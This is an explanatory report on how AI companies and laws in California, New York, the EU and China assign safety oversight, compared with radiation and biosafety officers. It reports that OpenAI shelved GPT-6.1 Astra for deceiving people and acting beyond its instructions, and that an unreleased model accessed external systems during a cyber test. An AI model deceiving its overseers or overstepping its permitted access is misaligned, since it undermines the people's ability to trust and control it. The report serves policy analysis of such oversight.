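Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Company experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They send the approved report and the colleagues' feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission.

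The two of them can't decide alone if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead with a risky model is that it adds little danger because rivals' models already pose similar risks. The board and the trust must then approve the report too.

The scaling officer has more formal authority than a biosafety officer does under NIH's rules. The nearest equivalent in the older fields is the safety officer under a Type B radioactive materials licence, who personally approves each new use.

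But the policy doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. If the chief executive wants to release a model and the officer thinks the risk assessment is inadequate, the officer can presumably hold up the report, since both have to approve it. However, they don't have to send the report to the board until they have approved it, so the chief executive could press the officer to give in before the directors heard about the dispute. The officer could go to the board voluntarily, but the policy doesn't include the duty to report being overruled that Braithwaite proposed.

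The policy also doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, or what qualifications the officer needs. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. A co-founder has much higher standing than Grimm had at Boulder. But a chief science officer helps build the models he has to assess, and a founder presumably owns a lot of the company's stock. The doctor in a small clinic who is also its radiation safety officer has a similar conflict of interest, with much less money at stake.

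Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, either to the scaling officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect people who report from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board, but under the policy it can choose whether to tell the public. An updated reporting policy, published in March 2026, also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026).

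At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, so many people have the information they would need to object. Under the policy before July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received the complete report. They now receive a version with a few redactions. Anthropic explained that, as the company grew, some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic must also have an outside expert review a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewer.

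Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The policy doesn't require consent from anyone outside the company. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed tests. The breach was minor, the reason was sensible, and Anthropic volunteered the information, but a hospital that misses an NRC deadline can't extend it on its own.

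### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI divides the work between an internal group that gives advice and a board committee that can delay a release.

The internal Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of OpenAI and oversees the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework's second version, from April 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

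The group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and can recommend deploying the model, strengthening its protections or waiting. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and makes the final decision, although it is expected to act on the group's guidance, according to AI News. The group is therefore an adviser, much as NIH first imagined the biosafety officer, but it advises the company's leaders rather than individual scientists. Employees can report suspected breaches under a company policy on raising concerns.

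The board committee has changed more. When OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and one of the directors leading it was Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it would have to examine (OpenAI, 2024). In September, Altman left the committee, and it gained the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with its safety concerns (Fortune, 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In less than four months, OpenAI had given an advisory committee a form of stop-work authority, and it could probably have taken that authority away as quickly.

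Reversing it became harder in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before allowing it to restructure its business, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the agreements. In the group's view, the most important concession requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

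The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which formally controls the for-profit company. In November 2025 the committee had four members, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter does not sit on the for-profit company's board, but California's agreement entitles him to attend all of that board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on AI standards at NIST, to the committee.

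These agreements give the committee some dual accountability, because state officials can object if OpenAI breaks its promises. But an attorney general is not a technical regulator, and the agreements came from a single negotiation about OpenAI's corporate structure. Neither state licenses the company's models the way the NRC licenses a hospital's radioactive material.

OpenAI's written rules are also changing. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers who is responsible for managing risk and how the company changes the framework. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices fit new laws, and that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. By August the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).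 The advisory group's duties may therefore have changed since April 2025.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, plans for handling a model that reached a warning threshold would go to bodies such as its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the framework was working. Google too can rewrite its rules, and it revised the framework in September 2025. It appears to have published less than Anthropic or OpenAI about how executives could overrule such bodies.

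### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

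Citing the Journal's story, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. This made the test results more serious, because people check less of what a model does when it works alone and so have fewer chances to notice that it has exceeded its instructions or misled them about the result.

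It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it but may not have made it, and press accounts attribute it only to OpenAI. The public evidence fits several possibilities. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release and persuaded the company's leaders, which would show that they listened to the group but not that it could have stopped them. Kolter's committee may have delayed the launch against management's wishes, which would be much better evidence that OpenAI has an effective internal check. Or executives may have dropped the model before either body had to act.

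OpenAI also set the standard itself. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risk tiers for loss of control, which seem the most relevant part, but Jain's explanation was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders can't tell from that how far the model fell short or whether the next one would face the same bar. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for what he called a seemingly unilateral decision, but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The two judgements are compatible. Philadelphia's veterans' hospital also deserved credit for finding the wrong seeds, but few people would argue that the NRC should therefore be abolished.

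OpenAI gave up a planned product, which is evidence that its safety tests can affect what it sells. It had also interrupted development in August, when it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, eWeek reported.

Still, Astra was a fairly easy case for a safety team to win. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or uses their accounts without permission, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold Astra back. A harder test would be a model that served paying customers well but could help a few people build a weapon. The danger would fall mostly on outsiders, and the safety team would have to argue against a product that its colleagues had good reason to consider a success.

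A company that cancels a model's release may still use the model itself. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover some models that only staff use, including any that carry out large-scale research autonomously.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections that each required. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. A past edition of the policy gave the company some flexibility. If a model needed stronger protections that weren't ready, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. But the commitment did not depend on what other companies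 did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. The policy still contains some promises to delay, but the strictest apply only to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or would dramatically speed up AI progress.

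| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
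| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and cannot make a strong safety argument | No commitment to delay |

The last situation is the most worrying, and it may also be common. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If so, Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead, and one careless competitor would rule out the second situation.

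Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI develops. The careful company also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

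This is a serious argument, and OpenAI had already accepted a version of it. Its April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm. But every company can make the same argument about the others, so there could be no company willing to stop. Anthropic's promise was valuable partly because it was unconditional. A critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

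An employee or customer who read the 2023 policy would have had little reason to expect an exception for competition. Some supporters of such commitments reply that the commitments were always meant to lead to government rules rather than to make one company stop alone, and some of the people who promoted them may have intended this.

Anthropic made the change while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, which also raised suspicion that the two were connected. Anthropic denied any connection, according to the blog ControlPlane Labs. The competitive argument is enough to explain the change on its own.

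Before the February change, a scaling officer who wanted to halt training could cite the company's own commitment. The officer has kept the same approval power but can no longer cite that rule, and a colleague can now answer that a rival is about to build the same thing. Radiation safety officers would face a similar problem if the NRC dropped ALARA, but they have no part in writing the NRC's rules, whereas Anthropic's officer is one of the two people who propose changes to its policy.

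**The statement of November 2026.** On 18 November, around the time of Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers cited the dropped pause commitments. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the debut, and that one speaker was a former employee who had resigned over safety.

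Amodei answered the wider criticism on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits are great. He also denied that Anthropic's strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wrote that a leading company can make good practices attractive to rivals, for instance when recruits choose Anthropic because of its practices. He conceded that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that Anthropic had made many mistakes.

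He also described steps Anthropic was taking. It had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. It was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Press accounts differ on what else it delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

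The delay counts against the claim that Anthropic will never slow down without a binding promise. In April Anthropic had added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. The delay may also have cost the company less than its argument about competition implies. Nolan reported that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence and investors may have been reacting to something else.

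But the critics' objection was about commitments, and a voluntary delay doesn't restore a commitment. Two days after the essay, the July version of the policy was still in force. Anthropic can end the delay when it chooses, even if its scaling officer disagrees, unless the policy requires the officer's approval and the officer withholds it.

### Compared with a radiation safety officer

Suppose Anthropic's scaling officer faces a dispute like the one at the hospital on Friday afternoon. A new model is due for release on Monday, and the team has not finished a safety test described in the last Risk Report. The head of the product team says earlier models always passed and customers are waiting.

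The officer can refuse to approve the release, much as the radiation safety officer could stop the unmeasured doses. But nobody at the hospital could rewrite the NRC's rule, whereas Anthropic has promised only to keep to the practices in its last Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes. Management could therefore release the model without the test and disclose this in the next report. If the policy itself prohibited this, the board could change the policy.

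The scaling officer's authority also comes from that policy rather than from a regulation. The policy has no equivalent of the NRC's conditions on who may replace the officer.

Protection from retaliation differs in a similar way. A radiation safety officer can complain to the Department of Labor, but under Anthropic's policy the company would investigate itself. Its promise not to retaliate is still useful, particularly since reports about the scaling officer can go to a director. New laws in California and the European Union give some outside backing to the frameworks and to people who report breaches of them.

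Company rules also impose no personal penalty like the NRC's ban on Grimm. A scaling officer who approved a misleading Risk Report might lose their job and reputation, but the policy would not stop another AI company from hiring them.

In other ways the company roles are stronger. The radiation safety officers in Boulder and Philadelphia knew too little about the daily work they oversaw, whereas Anthropic's officer receives the full Risk Report and the criticisms of it before the company acts, and decides alongside the chief executive. Kolter can attend the meetings where OpenAI's directors discuss safety, while few biosafety officers could expect to be present when a university's president decided whether to build a new laboratory.

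Company officers can also respond to dangers that no regulator has defined. The NRC decided both the Boulder and Philadelphia cases by applying a definition, but OpenAI could shelve Astra for being deceptive without waiting for a legal definition of deception. This flexibility is valuable while the technology changes quickly, but it helps only if the company's leaders want to use it.

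## Laws that bear on safety staff in AI companies

An AI company's board can't rewrite a statute the way it can rewrite the company's safety policy. California, New York, the European Union and China have all made rules that affect safety staff in AI companies, but none requires a post with the powers of a hospital's radiation safety officer.

These rules mix three things. A right to speak protects an employee who passes on information about a danger. A duty to report obliges somebody to tell the authorities. A power to stop lets somebody halt the work. Each place divides them up differently:

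| | Right to speak | Duty to report | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees responsible for the most serious risks; others under general law | The developer | Nobody, unless the company's own framework provides it |
| New York | General employment law only | The developer | Nobody, unless the company's own framework provides it |
| European Union | Workers, mainly under a separate whistleblower law | The developer | The European Commission; developers that follow the EU's code must also hold back models they judge too risky |
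| China | Not a main concern of the ethics review rules | The organisation, which registers its committee and riskier projects | An internal committee |

The American and European rules require the company, not its safety officer, to report incidents to the government. An officer who keeps quiet about an incident may still put the employer in breach.

### What California requires of developers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous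 year.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that these processes are carried out. The company decides how to set up that governance. The law does not require a safety officer, so it sets no qualifications for one and does not restrict who can dismiss them.

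A company's duty to comply with its own framework can still strengthen an officer's position. If the framework requires the officer to approve every release, releasing a model without that approval breaks state law. An executive who wanted to overrule the officer would have to consider how the attorney general, as well as the board, might respond.

But a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, and it could leave the officer's approval out of the framework. It can also change the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty applies to the document that the company publishes as its legal framework, so a promise in a separate voluntary policy may not count.

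Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the leading companies. The penalty applies to the developer, so the law has no equivalent of the NRC's orders barring individuals from licensed work.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

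- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

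Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone, and it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI would therefore not have had to report the deception that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra if that deception appeared only in such tests. A developer would also not have to report losing control of a model for a day if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived anyone. By contrast, NIH's draft biosafety policy would require a report of any incident at the two highest containment levels.

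Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state could learn of a danger this way before an incident, but it would be relying on the company's own assessment.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and employees' disclosures from California's public records law. State agencies must instead publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a report might explain how to steal a model. But the exemption means that nobody could use California's records law to check on AI companies the way Hammond used Texas's to check on Texas A&M.

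### Which employees California protects

SB 53's strongest provisions for safety staff are in the Labor Code. They protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Anthropic's scaling officer would clearly qualify, as would a researcher who tests whether models can help people make biological weapons. A product engineer who hears about a failed test probably would not. An outside evaluator would not qualify unless the company employed them.

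The definition depends on a person's responsibilities, which the employer assigns, so borderline cases could lead to disputes. A security engineer who guards model weights is probably covered, but a manager who only schedules releases might not be.

The legislature chose this narrow group deliberately. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the bill once protected employees generally and would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law does not require audits. Employees outside the protected group can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53, but that law mainly covers illegal conduct, and a company can do something dangerous without breaking the law.

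A covered employee has protection if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows either of two things:

- The company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The company has broken SB 53's rules for developers, which include the duty to follow its own framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. An employee who feared that a model would help thousands of people commit small frauds would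 have to point to a breach of the rules instead.

The employee may disclose the information to:

- the California attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The list does not include journalists, legislators or independent researchers. It also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their incident reports there and members of the public may too. A careful employee would report to the attorney general instead.

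The company may not retaliate against a covered employee for such a disclosure, or prevent it by contract. A confidentiality agreement can't stop a safety researcher from telling the attorney general that the company has broken its framework. The company must also remind covered employees of their rights, either with notices at work or in writing every year. Luskin (2025) criticised the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credited it with recognising that employees need such reminders and a secure way to report concerns.

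An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. For example, a developer that fired an evaluator a week after she called the attorney general would need good records of unrelated problems with her work.

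The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. The temporary order may matter most, because retaliation cases can be slow. Employees who win can recover reasonable legal fees.

A large developer must provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only a good-faith belief that the information they report indicates a serious danger or a violation. Every month, the company must update the employee who made the report on the investigation and on what it has done in response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

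The quarterly rule could matter a great deal to an officer whose chief executive has overruled them. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether the board would hear about such a dispute before a release, but a report through this channel must eventually reach the directors. If the release is only days away, though, they may not see the report until afterward. The officer may also find it hard to stay anonymous, because only four or five people might know the result of a particular test.

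Suppose a company commits in its framework to test for biological weapons risk before each release, and its managers decide to skip the test. One of the company's evaluators can tell the attorney general, who can seek a penalty, and her employer is not allowed to punish her for it. But SB 53 gives neither the evaluator nor the attorney general the power to hold the model back until someone has run the test, whereas the radiation safety officer in the earlier hospital example could stop the unmeasured doses.

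### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. On 27 March 2026, she signed an amending law with changes she had negotiated with the legislature.

The amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), copies much of SB 53, including its thresholds, framework and definition of a critical safety incident. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

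The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts that period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger closes a gap like the one that delayed Wisconsin's report to NIH about the detached hose, because a developer can't wait until its investigation is finished if the early facts already point to an incident.

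The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement must name a main contact, a second and a third. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

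The RAISE Act requires a company to name contacts, whose job is modest. The main contact is responsible for receiving inquiries from the government. Unlike a responsible official for select agents, the contact needs no government approval and could be a lawyer with no experience of model evaluations. The government still has someone to call, and the company might have to disclose a change of contact as a material change.

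The disclosure statement is a much weaker form of control than an NRC licence. Like a licence, it is something the developer needs to operate, but the office accepts it without judging whether the company is competent. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of costs. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 over a year, less than 0.1% of a large developer's revenue.

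MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version left out the whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in earlier drafts. New York's general whistleblower law still protects safety staff who report illegal conduct or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. But the RAISE Act does not require an anonymous channel, monthly updates or reports to directors.

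The new office can make rules and may consider requiring more reporting, such as what a company did after an incident. That power would probably let it require more detailed disclosures, but it is less clear that the office could require companies to have a qualified safety officer.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

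The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes one way to meet these duties. It is part of a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted with input from companies and others. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways, but a company that signs has a detailed set of commitments to follow.

**Who is responsible.** The Code has far more to say about safety staff than either American law. It describes an arrangement that large companies can adopt to show that they have allocated responsibility properly:

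| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks and the response to incidents | Executives who run activities that create risk, such as research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run those activities |
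| Giving the board assurance that it is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

The monitoring executive is the closest role in these laws to an embedded safety officer. The Code suggests titles such as chief risk officer. In 2024, Anthropic made its chief science officer its scaling officer. A company with that arrangement presumably could not rely on it to satisfy the Code, but it could appoint a different executive for the Code's purposes or argue that another structure divides responsibility clearly enough.

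Small companies face a looser requirement under which a member of the executive team must do the monitoring but may also work on research and products. The NRC makes a similar concession to small clinics, and both risk having people check their own work.

The Code does not limit a company's freedom to dismiss the monitoring executive. Nor does it give that person a veto.

**Resources.** Companies that sign the Code must ensure that their boards and executives oversee the resources for people with these responsibilities. Those resources include staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is a useful addition, because an evaluator without enough of it can't test a large model thoroughly. But the Code requires only "appropriate" resources, which is no more precise than the NRC's "sufficient".

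**Non-retaliation.** The Code's promise on retaliation covers anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to think true. It lists dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace as forms of retaliation. However, the promise appears in a list of examples of a "healthy risk culture", alongside staff surveys and clear messages from leaders. The Code commits companies to promoting such a culture, so an employee would find it hard to use this promise alone in court.

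Employees get firmer protection from the EU's whistleblower directive and the national laws that implement it. The experts who led the drafting thought those protections had gaps. They urged the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to create a dedicated channel for AI disclosures, with anonymous communication and response deadlines. The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025.

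**Incident reports.** The Code sets deadlines by the type of harm, so a cyberattack triggers a faster report than an injury:

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or certain breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days |

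Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The Code covers many more events than California's law. It requires companies to report a serious injury to one person, and to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt.

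**Stopping a model.** By signing, a company agrees to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add protections and reassess the model, and may have to restrict or withdraw it. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them.

Before release, the company must also send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and explains how it was made. The Office does not have to approve the report first, whereas the NRC must approve a licence. An officer could still use the requirement internally, because a chief executive will find it harder to ignore an objection if the company has to describe its decision to a regulator.

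The European Commission can enforce the EU AI Act from outside the company. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026 and to include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

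How well the AI Office can use these powers depends partly on whether it has enough people who understand the models. The experts behind the Code wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that much of the best talent would go elsewhere if the office kept to ordinary government pay and hiring.

### China's ethics review committees

China gives more power to a body inside the organisation. Its *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other government bodies issued in 2023, apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An organisation working in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics review committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas.

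The committee needs at least seven members. They must include men and women, people from outside the organisation, and experts in the relevant science and in subjects such as ethics and law. The organisation has to provide staff, office space and money, and protect the committee's independence.

Researchers need the committee's approval before they start work within its remit. The committee reviews approved projects, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them. An American biosafety committee has similar powers, but this committee's authority comes from government rules that apply to companies whether or not they take public research money.

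In China, some projects need a second review by outside experts, which a local authority or the industry's government department organises. The 2023 list of these projects includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. These categories overlap only partly with the catastrophic risks in SB 53. For example, a chatbot with political influence might need outside review in China, but an American safety team would probably worry more about a model that could design a pathogen.

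In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specifically for AI ethics. The draft kept the internal committees and outside expert review, and provided for service centres that could help organisations with reviews. These centres would be especially useful to small companies, and would play a role similar to that of the commercial firms that run biosafety committees for American companies that need one.

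The committee formally has the power to stop work, but it may have the same weaknesses as American biosafety committees. Outside review could correct a committee that is too lenient with colleagues, but it can't cover projects that nobody submits.

### Whether federal law will override the states

The US state laws could lose much of their effect if Congress pre-empted them by passing a law that overrode state rules on the same subject. SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law pre-empts it. As of 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts at pre-emption had come from the executive branch, and none was a statute.

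In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House published recommendations for legislation in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to pre-empt state law.

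Pressure can weaken an AI law even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower, weaker one in May 2026 while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the same day. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require of companies.

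According to a summary on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50, the bill would also give the secretary of commerce emergency powers, which neither state law includes, to suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The largest developers would need continuing assessments from licensed outside organisations. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Both proposals would give government officials, rather than anyone inside the company, the power to stop a model.

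California's protection against retaliation matters a great deal to safety staff. Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas that the FRONTIER Act names, but even if California's protection survived, it could become narrower. Covered employees may now report either a serious danger or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers. If federal law displaced those rules, employees could no longer rely on a breach of them and might have to show a catastrophic danger, which is much harder to do when the only evidence is one skipped test.

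Congress could replace the lost protection. ArcaMax, a news site, reported in June that Trahan's office wanted an earlier House draft to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and to create national whistleblower standards. In November, Trahan proposed a version that would set a federal minimum and keep more protective state laws in force. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, when the sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. Until Congress acts, SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January.

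## Proposals to copy these roles into AI companies, and the objections

American and European law does not require AI companies to have a safety officer. Since at least 2019, people have suggested that AI should borrow from biosafety, but most have wanted to copy its licences, committees and hazard levels. Fewer have proposed a mandatory officer, and those who have would give the officer duties but little power.

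### Early proposals, 2019 to 2023

In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) looked for ways to stop criminals and propagandists from exploiting research on fake images, voices and text. Their list of biosafety practices includes a "lab safety officer", whom they describe as an insider responsible for enforcing safety, a stronger role than the one in NIH's rules. But they did not include the officer among the practices they thought machine learning should particularly copy, which included review by outside experts, training, and graded hazard levels with an organisation to define them.

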